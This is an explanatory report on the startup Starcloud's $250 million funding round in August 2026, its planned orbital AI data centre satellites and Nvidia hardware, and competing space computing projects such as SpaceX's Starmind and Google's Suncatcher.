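# Starcloud's $250 million round and the plan to put AI data centres in orbit

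## The August 2026 funding round

Starcloud is an American startup that builds satellites to run artificial intelligence (AI) chips in orbit. Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded it in 2024, and it is based in Redmond, Washington. It was called Lumen Orbit until early 2025, when it changed its name to avoid a trademark conflict, according to Quartz (2026). On 21 August 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Most public information about the deal comes from the company's press release (Starcloud, 2026). Starcloud had by then flown one satellite and had 25 employees, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*.

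### What an orbital data centre is

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites whose main job is to run the kind of computer chips used in data centres on the ground. For AI, these are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it usually occupies many tightly linked chips at once. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or analyse data.

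The industry measures the size of a data centre by the power it draws, in kilowatts (thousands of watts), megawatts (millions) or gigawatts (billions). Starcloud's planned production satellite, Starcloud-3, would weigh about three tonnes and draw 200 kilowatts. Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*, compares that with the consumption of a few dozen homes; the largest data centre campuses under construction on the ground will draw as much as several million homes. Starcloud's long-term goal is 88,000 satellites with a total of 20 gigawatts of computing. All of them would be in low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground.

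The main attraction is sunlight, which reaches a satellite in the right orbit almost all the time. Its solar panels can therefore power the chips without a grid connection or interruptions from the weather. Johnston told O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, that orbital data centres would also save the fresh water used for cooling on Earth. In its original pitch on the website of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Starcloud said they would also avoid the permits that slow construction.

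### The price of the round

Starcloud calls the August round a Series A extension. A Series A is a startup's first large round of venture funding, after smaller early sums, and an extension adds money to that round later. Starcloud had announced its $170 million Series A on 30 March 2026. Extensions often bring in a modest extra amount at or near the original price, but this one was bigger than the original round and came at nearly twice the price. Starcloud could just as well have called it a Series B. The company had already used the term "extension" for part of the March round. In the corrected version of its March release, Starcloud (2026) described an initial round under the venture capital firm Benchmark and an "extension round" that Benchmark led jointly with the private equity group EQT.

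The $2.3 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the $250 million just raised. Excluding that money, investors valued the company at $2.05 billion. The Information reported that the March valuation of $1.1 billion also included that round's investment. The table shows each round's valuation before the new money, and the share of the company the investment would buy if all of it went into new shares at the stated valuation.

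| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $170 million | $250 million |
| Post-money valuation | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Value before the new money | $930 million | $2.05 billion |
| Share of the company sold | about 15% | about 11% |
| Total raised to date | $200 million | $450 million |

*Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026) describes the valuation as having more than doubled in five months. That is correct, but $250 million of the increase is cash from the round itself. Without that cash, the valuation rose from $1.1 billion to $2.05 billion, a paper gain of about 86% for someone who bought in March, if Starcloud issued no other shares in the meantime.

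Very little happened in orbit to justify the higher valuation. Starcloud-1, the company's only satellite, had been in orbit since November 2025, and the launch of its successor, Starcloud-2, slipped from 2026 to 2027 between the March and August announcements. Most of the rise in valuation also came long before August. About a month after the March round, The Information reported that Starcloud was negotiating another round of $200 million or more, which would value the company at roughly $2.2 billion with the new money included. The trade publication SpaceNews confirmed this with its own source in *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status*. Subtracting the $200 million gives a valuation of $2 billion before the investment, almost exactly the equivalent figure in August. The proposed valuation had therefore roughly doubled within weeks of the March round.

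Investor demand explains the jump in Starcloud's valuation better than engineering does. In March, Johnston said that Starcloud could easily have raised three times as much at the same price. In Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, he said that investors who wanted a stake in orbital computing had few alternatives because "you can't back Google, you can't back Amazon". If he was right about the demand, the March shares were probably too cheap, and part of the later jump is a correction. Much of the rest is due to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which made orbital data centres a key part of the case for its stock market listing. Johnston told a SpaceNews event on 30 April that demand was strong "especially since Elon has been so vocal about the possibilities". Jayaprakash (2026), in *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding*,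 also credits the listing with reviving interest in space companies. But the listing has weakened Johnston's argument that investors have few alternatives, since anyone who wants exposure to orbital computing can now buy SpaceX shares instead.

A private valuation is also less informative than a stock market price. The August investors bought roughly a ninth of the company, and the headline valuation applies the price they paid to every share. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold for little, so that price can overstate the value of other shareholders' stakes. Starcloud has not published the rights attached to the new shares.

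### How the total comes to $450 million

Starcloud gives its total funding as $450 million, of which $420 million came from the two 2026 rounds. It raised the rest before the Series A. The company's March release put total funding at $200 million, including $170 million from the Series A, which leaves about $30 million from earlier. In December 2025, Johnston put the earlier funding at "about $34 million" in *Starcloud plans its next power plays after training first AI model* (2025), an article from the Seattle news site GeekWire. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, uses the same number. That would bring the total to $454 million, and the $4 million difference looks like rounding.

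Starcloud says $3 million of pre-seed funding paid for the design, construction and launch of Starcloud-1 in 21 months. That record was part of its pitch in March, when it became the fastest company in Y Combinator's history to reach a valuation of $1 billion, 17 months after its "demo day", when startups leaving the programme present to investors. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud on the March round, gave the same size, valuation and lead investors. Payload and Sacra both list Macquarie Capital as a participant, but Starcloud's corrected release does not.

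Even $450 million is small compared with the company's ambitions. Spread over 20 gigawatts, it comes to a little more than two cents per watt, so the full constellation would need far more capital from investors or customers. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, an interview on Sequoia Capital's site, Johnston predicted that within ten years companies would spend close to a trillion dollars a year on computing in space. Neither of Starcloud's 2026 funding releases gives a revenue figure.

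### What Starcloud will spend it on

In August Starcloud said it would use the new capital for more manufacturing capacity, engineering work with the chipmaker Nvidia, and "procurement of future launch allocation". It did not say how much would go to each. The Next Web wrote that a large part of the money is for rockets, which is plausible, but no published figure supports it.

The manufacturing money goes towards production lines for Starcloud-3 at a new 100,000-square-foot factory in Woodinville, Washington. Many satellite companies buy their spacecraft, or large parts of them, from specialist builders. Johnston, who worked on satellite projects for national space agencies at the consultancy McKinsey, rejected that route because "the cost equation is brutal", as quoted in SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. Building in-house also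 means hiring. Starcloud had 13 employees in March and told Payload it wanted as many as 50 by the end of the year. By August it was about a third of the way there.

The work with Nvidia concerns the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a version of Nvidia's current generation of data centre hardware for use in orbit. The two companies made their collaboration public in March 2026. Starcloud expects its satellites to serve as an early test platform for the module, which did not yet exist in August and which Johnston hopes to fly in late 2028. His engineers are working on three design problems, as The Next Web relays from an interview he gave to the technology site TechCrunch:

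- how hot the chips can run, which fixes the size of the radiators, the panels that shed the satellite's heat
- where to put the shielding against radiation
- how to make the hardware survive the shaking of a launch

A launch allocation is a reserved place on a future rocket. Launch contracts were already among the stated uses of the March money, but securing them had become more urgent by August because SpaceX plans to retire its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 and its much larger successor, Starship, was not yet in regular service. Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* presents the round as partly a response to satellite operators' growing fear of a launch shortage. Starcloud's only known bookings were for two Starcloud-2 satellites in 2027, on rideshare flights, where many customers share the space and the price. It had not said what a further launch contract would cost or whether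 it held one. Money helps less with launches than with the round's other two purposes, hiring engineers and equipping a factory, because Starcloud depends on another company to have its rocket ready.

### The investors and their interests

The investment firm Manhattan West led the round. Starcloud named five new investors: Nvidia, Cisco Investments, Cedar Capital, Goanna Capital and Standard Capital. Benchmark, EQT, Soma, NFX and 776 returned from earlier rounds, along with others that the company did not identify. Besides hoping for a profit on their shares, several investors have something to gain or protect in their other businesses. They have said little about their reasons beyond short statements in the press releases, so most of what follows is inferred from what they own and sell.

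Manhattan West had already invested in Starcloud in March. Ken Abdalla and Lauren Selig led the August deal for the firm, and Selig joined Starcloud's board as an observer, a role that normally lets an investor attend meetings without voting. (Benchmark got a full board seat in March for its partner Chetan Puttagunta.) According to Payload, Manhattan West has also invested in SpaceX, the rocket maker Relativity Space and the space station company Axiom. Starcloud depends on SpaceX for launches, but SpaceX is also developing an AI satellite that Deutscher describes as having similar computing capacity to Starcloud-3. An investor in both companies does reasonably well whichever of them ends up selling computing from orbit, and does better if Starcloud also buys many launches from SpaceX.

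Nvidia has the most obvious interest, because it sells the chips and will want its own hardware in orbit if data centres there become a real market. Starcloud-1 carried an Nvidia H100, the first data-centre-grade GPU to reach space, and Nvidia's engineers have obtained operating data from the satellite that no test on the ground can fully reproduce. Johnston, who is not a neutral source, said that this data was the reason Nvidia invested when it did, and that Nvidia examined the technology more thoroughly than any venture capital firm had. Cisco provided a statement for Starcloud's release, but Nvidia did not.

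The size of Nvidia's investment is uncertain too. The reported figure of $25 million comes from one unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch, and The Next Web noted that neither company had confirmed it. If it is right, Nvidia supplied a tenth of the round and owns about 1% of Starcloud. That would be enough to earn Nvidia goodwill and a close view of the engineering, but it would give the company little control and would not be a large bet on orbital computing.

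Cisco makes the networking equipment that connects computers within and between data centres. Starcloud said that Cisco would bring expertise in networking and optical systems, and Aleem Rizvon of Cisco Investments spoke of carrying the company's experience with secure data centres into an "emerging world". A constellation of thousands of computing satellites would need a lot of networking equipment. Cisco faces competition from SpaceX, which signed a contract with Starcloud in May for the laser terminals that will link Starcloud's first satellites.

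EQT, whose venture arm co-led the March round, has the most to protect because it owns more than 70 data centres on the ground. Some of those would lose value if computing in orbit ever became cheaper, and a stake in Starcloud is an inexpensive hedge against that. The stake may also help EQT's data centre companies judge how serious the threat is. Monolith Power Systems, which makes chips that regulate electrical power, invested in March and could become a supplier. Benchmark and the smaller funds have no obvious motive beyond the return.

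Starcloud's business model allows for partners of this kind. According to GeekWire, Starcloud provides a "box", a satellite with solar power, cooling and communications, and its partners supply and operate the chips inside. Under that plan, Nvidia would often sell GPUs to Starcloud's customers, and Starcloud would act as their landlord. In April, Johnston said that he expected SpaceX to use its orbital capacity mainly for Musk's own companies and that Starcloud would sell power and infrastructure to others.

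### What rests on Starcloud's word

Starcloud supplied the amount, the valuation, the list of investors and the running total. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since the talks that reporters uncovered in the spring closely match the final terms, and a named lead investor would have objected to false claims. But a private company does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the whole $250 million arrived at once or depends on later milestones.

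In the same release, Starcloud says it was the first to train an AI model in space and the first to run a version of Google's Gemini there, but The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the company has verified these claims. Starcloud has also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellite systems, for permission to operate the 88,000 satellites, but had not received it at the time of the round.

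Jayaprakash's wire report misstated the third use of the money as "procurement for newer products", which sounds like buying equipment. Starcloud's release refers to launches.

### Developments up to December 2026

The August round appears to be Starcloud's most recent as of early December 2026. The larger change since then came on 1 December, when NVIDIA (2026) announced a computing platform for orbital data centres in partnership with SpaceX, built around hardware called Kyber Galaxy. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a joint redesign by Nvidia and SpaceX engineers of Vera Rubin, the generation of technology that the Space-1 module also draws on. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that it will go into SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites and potentially into other companies' AI spacecraft.

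If Nvidia sells the platform widely, Starcloud could fly space-ready hardware without developing as much of it itself. But Nvidia is designing the chips with SpaceX, which is Starcloud's largest competitor and also the company it needs for its launches, so Nvidia's August investment may not mean that Starcloud will get the best chips first.

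## What Starcloud has flown and what it plans to build

Starcloud has described four generations of satellite and flown only the first. The last, Starcloud-4, is a concept for a single structure several kilometres across. The table gives the company's figures for the other three and the mass per kilowatt calculated from them.

| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 | Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2025 | 2027 (plan) | 2028 (plan) |
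| Rocket | SpaceX rideshare | rideshare | Starship |
| Mass | 60 kg | 450 kg | about 3,000 kg |
| Power | about 1 kW | about 8 kW | about 200 kW |
| Mass per kilowatt | 60 kg | 56 kg | 15 kg |

### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 reached orbit about six months after the May 2025 launch date Starcloud first gave on Y Combinator's site. It is the size of a small fridge. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it carries four other Nvidia GPUs besides the H100. Starcloud says the satellite offered roughly 100 times as much GPU computing as was previously available in orbit. This is believable because most earlier AI chips in space were small, low-power processors.

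The satellite can use its chips only in bursts. Starcloud's engineers submerged the motherboard, the power system and the GPUs in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat by melting. Once it has melted, the chips have to pause or slow down until it solidifies, and Johnston said that the system could not run continuously. The published power figures also suggest intermittent use. In an interview with McKinsey, *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston describes Starcloud-1 as a roughly one-kilowatt satellite. But he told SpaceNews that the 8 kilowatts of Starcloud-2 would be around 100 times what Starcloud-1 generates, which would be about 80 watts. An H100 at full load draws between 350 and 700 watts, depending on the version. Johnston's two figures can both be right if the solar panels supply 80 watts on average and batteries deliver a kilowatt for short periods.

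Starcloud-1 could show that an H100 survives a launch and works in orbit, but not that a satellite can keep one busy around the clock, as a data centre has to. Johnston conceded to McKinsey that "calling it a data center is a stretch".

The December 2025 training run that made the satellite well known was tiny. Starcloud trained NanoGPT, a model from a program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to show how language models work. The training text was Shakespeare, according to Parameter's *Nvidia chip powers breakthrough space AI training mission*. Karpathy's standard Shakespeare exercise trains a model of about ten million parameters on about a megabyte of text, which takes roughly three minutes on one A100, the H100's predecessor. Starcloud may have used other settings, but nothing suggests a much larger job. Developers train leading models, which have hundreds of billions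 of parameters or more, for months on tens of thousands of GPUs.

The model that Starcloud ran on the satellite and calls a version of Gemini was almost certainly from Gemma, Google's family of much smaller models that anyone can download. Payload and Parameter both name Gemma. Futurism's *Ground Control to AI Tom* quotes a message the model generated in orbit that includes the words "I'm Gemma". Starcloud's own page making the Gemini claim quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Starcloud presumably calls the model a version of Gemini because Google develops both from the same research. The difference matters because Gemini runs on Google's own servers, while a Gemma model can run on a single good GPU.

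The company also reports that it fine-tuned a model in orbit, which means it trained a finished model a little further on new data. Johnston said the H100 had never needed a restart, though the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention in later designs. This is encouraging, but it is based on one chip that ran intermittently. Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 was already running work for military customers, whom he did not name.

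### Starcloud-2

Starcloud-2 has to cool its chips continuously, which its predecessor could not do. Liquid flows past heatsinks next to the GPUs and carries the heat to a radiator that unfolds in orbit. Johnston told SpaceNews that it would be the largest deployable radiator on any commercial spacecraft. Starcloud has tested the system in vacuum chambers. Johnston expects that scaling it up for Starcloud-3 will be "pretty simple", but nobody can judge that until the smaller version has worked in space.

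In its early pitch, Starcloud promised a second launch in the second half of 2026, and Parameter later gave the month as October. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that he would launch one satellite in 2026 and a near-copy, Starcloud-2.1, in 2027. Only the first has been delayed, by at least a few months, to 2027. Neither had flown by early December 2026.

Parameter described the payload as several H100s and hardware from Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Deutscher adds storage equipment and a data backup module, and reports that the satellite will handle both training and inference. Johnston described a ten-kilowatt system to McKinsey and called it "rack-scale", after the cabinets that hold servers in a data centre. The term is generous, because *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), the white paper on the founders' original design,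 puts one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs at 120 kilowatts. Eight kilowatts is a fifteenth of that, enough for perhaps ten H100s at full load.

Despite its small size, Starcloud-2 may be important to the company's survival. Johnston expects it to be the first Starcloud satellite to earn more than it costs to design, build and launch, partly because other organisations are paying to put their own equipment on board. He told SpaceNews that Starcloud could "basically tread water" by launching more of these satellites on Falcon 9 until Starship was flying. SpaceX plans to retire Falcon 9 in 2028, so Starcloud may not be able to do that for long.

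In the most recent flight news, *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the American space company Firefly would carry a prototype Starcloud data centre, SC-1, to lunar orbit in 2028. The payload will travel on Firefly's Elytra spacecraft, so Starcloud does not have to build a whole satellite. The mission could win the company customers near the Moon, but it does little to test the large panels and radiators that its main plan requires.

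### Starcloud-3

The business plan depends on Starcloud-3. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it would be the first of the company's satellites to compete on cost with data centres on the ground. It would have 25 times the power of Starcloud-2, and its solar panels would cover an area the size of several tennis courts.

Johnston says the design suits mass production because it has few parts, which he listed for SpaceNews as "solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals". The terminals use lasers to pass data to other satellites, so Starcloud-3 does not need the large antennas that account for much of an internet satellite's weight and cost. Starcloud-3 needs only small batteries because it would fly in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path along the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. It would also have only one reaction wheel, a heavy flywheel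 that turns the spacecraft, while most satellites carry at least three. The satellite is very long, so Earth's gravity pulls slightly harder on its near end than on its far end, which keeps it pointing at the ground with little other control.

The satellite folds up to fit the slot through which Starship will release SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites one at a time. Johnston calls this the "Pez dispenser". He expects 50 Starcloud-3s to fit on one flight, for a total of 10 megawatts. But at three tonnes each, they would weigh 150 tonnes, and the founders assumed in their white paper that a Starship-class rocket could lift 100 tonnes to this orbit. At that limit, a flight would carry 33 satellites, for a total of 6.6 megawatts.

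Weight is also the hardest part of the design to accept without evidence. Starcloud-2 needs 56 kg of spacecraft per kilowatt of power, and Starcloud-3 would need 15 kg. A larger satellite saves some weight per kilowatt because the flight computer, reaction wheel and laser terminals do not have to grow with the power. But the panels and radiators do, so they would have to be much lighter per kilowatt than any Starcloud has flown.

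Starcloud's statements don't make clear whether 200 kilowatts is a Starcloud-3's total power or only its power for computing. Deutscher describes it as the power of the graphics cards together with the cooling and heat-rejection equipment, which would make it the total. But Johnston multiplies 200 kilowatts by 50 satellites to get 10 megawatts of computing per launch, which would mean that all of it goes to the chips. The total is the safer reading. In the white paper, the expected overhead is about the same as in the most efficient data centres on the ground, where cooling and power conversion add around a tenth to the electricity that the computers use. With that overhead, a 200-kilowatt total would leave roughly 180 kilowatts for computing, more than enough to run one of the 72-GPU racks of 2024.

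In March 2026 Johnston said that Starcloud had welded the chassis of a Starcloud-3 and could start flying the satellites in mid to late 2028. He acknowledged in the McKinsey interview that this might slip to 2029 or 2030.

### Starcloud-4 and the original design

Starcloud-4 returns to the company's original idea. Feilden and colleagues' 2024 white paper proposed a single 5-gigawatt data centre in orbit, with a solar array 4 km by 4 km. On the paper's own assumptions about the solar cells, an array that size would produce closer to 4.3 gigawatts. Rockets would deliver computing containers of up to 100 tonnes, each holding about 300 racks and drawing about 40 megawatts. Each container would dock with a central spine through a single port for power, data and coolant. The structure would grow outwards from the middle as rockets delivered solar and radiator modules.

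The founders designed all this for training. During a training run the chips constantly exchange results, so the containers would have to be within a few hundred metres of one another. Training also needs a lot of data, which the founders suggested sending by laser link or in "data shuttles", small modules full of storage drives that would go up on a rocket and dock with the data centre. Old containers could be replaced, so the data centre would last at least ten years, and its cooling and power systems perhaps 15.

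Feilden and colleagues thought that fewer than 100 launches might carry the computing for the 5-gigawatt data centre, with a similar number for the panels and radiators. At 40 megawatts per launch, the computing alone would take 125 launches, but they expected racks to become more powerful. A single launcher flying three times a day could then put up the whole data centre in two to three months. Two hundred launches of 100 tonnes each would carry 20,000 tonnes, or 4 kg per kilowatt, and Starcloud-3 would weigh nearly four times as much per kilowatt. One big structure may weigh somewhat less than many small satellites, but most of the difference is probably because the data centre was a concept, while Starcloud-3 is a machine that engineers have to build.

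Deutscher describes Starcloud-4 much as the white paper does, as a cylinder with many container-shaped modules of liquid-cooled servers. She says its solar array covers 2.5 square miles, while O'Callaghan gives 16 square kilometres, or 6.2 square miles, for the large data centre that Starcloud has talked about. O'Callaghan's figure matches the white paper. A square of that area has sides of four kilometres, or 2.5 miles, so Deutscher's figure is probably the length of a side rather than the area.

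Johnston no longer presents this structure as a near-term goal. He told Sequoia Capital that to train a leading model in space, Starcloud would need a data centre at least as large as the largest on Earth. He put the largest at perhaps 300 megawatts, and expected that figure to reach 3 gigawatts by the time anyone could dock together 300 megawatts in orbit. He also expects training to eventually make up less than 1% of all AI computing. Inference suits small satellites much better, because each one can answer its own requests without constant contact with the others.

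He said the early pictures of a giant structure were meant to stop people from saying that training in space was impossible. That explanation understates how far the plan has changed, since the white paper *Why we should train AI in space* treated inference as a use for spare capacity. The new plan is more realistic because a constellation of separate satellites needs no assembly in orbit, and Starcloud can start selling with the first one.

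### The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module

Starcloud hopes to use Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in Starcloud-3, whose usefulness will depend heavily on its chips. Nvidia (2026) announced the module on 16 March 2026, saying only that it would be available "at a later date". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) explains that the underlying Vera Rubin chip combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera central processor, the general-purpose chip that manages the rest of the computer.

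Nvidia says the module's Rubin GPU delivers up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100 for inference in space. That figure is the manufacturer's best case, and Nvidia did not give the module's weight or power consumption. On a satellite with a fixed 200 kilowatts of power, computing per watt matters more than computing per chip.

Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin in volume to customers on the ground in July 2026, and it brings out a new generation about once a year. If Starcloud flies the module in late 2028 as it hopes, the Vera Rubin chips on board will be about two generations old on arrival and will still have years of service ahead of them, while a data centre on the ground could buy newer ones.

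In December 2026, Nvidia announced a newer system, Kyber Galaxy. It fits 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 central processors into a third of the usual space and is due to launch with SpaceX in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026). If SpaceX and Starcloud both keep to their schedules, SpaceX will have Rubin chips in orbit about a year earlier. On its product page, Nvidia offers Kyber Galaxy in two classes, NVL72 and NVL4, and describes it as the part of its space platform for data-centre-class inference. It is unclear whether Space-1 remains a separate product. The larger Kyber Galaxy is roughly what a 200-kilowatt satellite could power, so it might also suit Starcloud-3, if Nvidia sells it to SpaceX's competitors.

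### The factory and the production target

In August, The Next Web reported that the Woodinville factory was 100,000 square feet, or about 9,300 square metres. SpaceNews had reported 3,000 square metres in March, so Starcloud may have taken more space in between.

Johnston wrote on LinkedIn that the company intends to work up to building 100 satellites a week. That would mean finishing one every 100 minutes, day and night, and shipping 300 tonnes of spacecraft a week. Starcloud has launched 60 kg so far. It plans to let customers supply the chips, the most expensive component, but it would still have to make or buy vast areas of solar panel and radiator.

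The factory's production target is too low for the capacity Johnston has described. One hundred satellites a week would add 20 megawatts a week, or about 1 gigawatt a year. SpaceNews reported that Starcloud wants to launch hundreds of satellites a month and add tens of gigawatts a year. That launch rate fits the factory's target, but adding even 10 gigawatts a year would take 50,000 satellites, nearly ten times the target. Johnston's larger figure would require hundreds of Starship flights a month, each carrying 50 satellites.

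### How far away 88,000 satellites is

With 88,000 satellites at the 200 kilowatts planned for Starcloud-3, the constellation would have 17.6 gigawatts. Johnston evidently rounds this up; he told McKinsey that it would be "on the order of" 20. The two satellites booked for 2027 have 16 kilowatts in total, less than a millionth of the 20-gigawatt goal.

At 100 satellites a week, Starcloud would need 17 years to build 88,000, which is longer than each satellite would last. Starcloud's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), the technical form for its licence application, gives an estimated operational lifetime of five years. The American Astronomical Society (2026) cites the same figure in its objections to the constellation. Johnston told Sequoia Capital "five, six years", to match the useful life of the chips, and added that the satellites might run for longer because their energy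 costs nothing in orbit.

If each satellite lasted five years, the constellation would level off at about 26,000 satellites, far short of 88,000, because after five years of full production old satellites would retire as fast as new ones arrived. Together they would have 5.2 gigawatts of power, roughly the same as Hyperion, the data centre Meta is building in Louisiana. A six-year life would raise the number of satellites to about 31,000.

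To keep all 88,000 in orbit, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 satellites a year. At 50 satellites to a rocket, that would take 352 Starship flights a year, nearly one a day. If each rocket could lift only the 100 tonnes that the founders assumed in 2024, Starcloud would need about 530 flights a year.

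## Why companies want computing in orbit, and who else is trying

Companies are looking at orbit mainly because it has become hard to get large amounts of electricity quickly on the ground. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the growth. Average demand would rise from about 55 gigawatts to 114. Starcloud's full 20 gigawatts would cover about a third of that increase, but almost none of that capacity could be in orbit by 2030.

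The world as a whole can generate that much. O'Callaghan notes that data centres used only 1.5% of its electricity in 2024. But they cluster in a few regions, and their developers want the power within a year or two.

### Grid queues and local opposition

In parts of Britain and North America, securing power for a new AI data centre can take five to 15 years, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The queues for power probably overstate real demand, because developers often apply at several sites for the same project. The IEA does not expect developers to finish everything they have planned.

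The IEA also blames shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment for slowing growth. A satellite needs the same chips and memory as a data centre on the ground, so moving to orbit would relieve only some of these limits.

Local opposition is the other obstacle. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists the opponents' main complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. But a Gallup poll in the spring of 2026 also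 found opposition to local data centres, so it probably extends beyond the places that voted.

Startups have built their pitch around these complaints. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) quotes Euwyn Poon, the founder of the Los Angeles startup Orbital, as saying that on the ground "we're short on power, land, and water all at once". SpaceX makes a narrower claim on its *Starmind* product page, calling satellites the fastest way to add computing because power on Earth is increasingly hard to find.

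### Power without the grid

A data centre does not have to wait for the grid, though. Epoch AI, a research institute, and others argue that developers can generate their own electricity with gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries. This costs more than grid power, but AI companies can afford it because they spend far more on chips than on electricity. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre, paying twice as much for it raises the total by only a tenth. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips ready to install would lose more by leaving them idle for a year than by paying extra for power.

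Musk's AI company, xAI, ran its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines instead of waiting for the utility to supply all the power. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so the company with the largest orbital plan also has direct experience of the main alternative.

Off-grid power also has limits. Turbines are in short supply and worsen the air pollution that neighbours complain about. Solar panels and batteries avoid the pollution but need a lot of land. That land can be far from any town, however, because users will rarely notice the few extra milliseconds an answer takes to arrive from a remote desert.

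Power is therefore unlikely to stop AI from growing on the ground, though it will make the growth slower and more expensive in places. That makes it harder for orbital computing to compete. Starcloud tends to compare itself with a project waiting for a grid connection, but a developer in a hurry would compare it with installing solar panels or turbines. Space Daily also points out that a company may get servers to a launch pad before a stalled project on the ground gets its power, but that a few servers do not replace a huge data centre.

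### The rival projects

Four of the eight projects in the table have working AI hardware in orbit. The other four, including SpaceX's, had not launched any by early December 2026, as far as public reports show.

| Project | AI hardware in orbit | Satellites planned | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | **Yes:** one satellite with an H100 and four other GPUs | 88,000 (FCC application) | $450 million raised |
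| Google, Project Suncatcher | **Yes:** one satellite with four AI chips | no number announced | Google's own, amount not published |
| Kepler | **Yes:** ten relay satellites with small AI chips | no separate computing constellation announced | over $200 million raised, mostly for data relay |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | **Yes:** 12 satellites with small AI chips | 2,800 | total not published |
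| SpaceX, Starmind | **No** | up to 1 million (FCC approved in part) | about $75 billion from its stock market listing, for all its businesses |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | **No** | up to 51,600 (FCC application) | amount not published |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede | **No** | up to 20,000 (FCC application) | $275 million in its latest round |
| Orbital | **No** | up to 100,000 (FCC application) | $5 million raised |

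The number of satellites companies plan to launch is almost useless as a measure of progress. The five American applications add up to about 1.26 million satellites, while Broadband Breakfast put the number in orbit in July at roughly 17,000. Applying costs very little compared with building anything. When Orbital applied, it was five months old and had raised $5 million, or $50 for each satellite it proposed.

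Google is the most recent of the companies to reach orbit. On 1 October 2026 it launched a prototype satellite carrying four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for its own data centres. Google built the satellite with the Earth-imaging company Planet and launched it on a SpaceX rideshare flight (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google's team has made contact with the satellite and says it is working as expected (Xinhua, 2026, *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space*). The company describes the project, called Suncatcher, as long-term research and is not selling computing in orbit. But it may be preparing for something larger, as the Wall Street Journal reported in May that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was discussing a launch deal with SpaceX.

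Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, has a more modest business relaying other satellites' data by laser. The ten satellites it launched in January 2026 also carry about 40 of Nvidia's Orin processors, small chips meant for robots and similar machines. Customers can use them to process data before sending it to the ground. Kepler does not need computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on Earth, because its customers' data is already in space.

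The Chinese satellite company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025, six months before Starcloud-1. Together, the satellites can reportedly perform five quadrillion operations per second, roughly as many as two or three H100 chips at low precision. Chinese state media have since announced plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

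Starcloud can fairly claim the most powerful single GPU among the early entrants, but others have also flown hardware, and its lead is small. All the hardware the four projects have described would amount to less than one 72-GPU rack on the ground.

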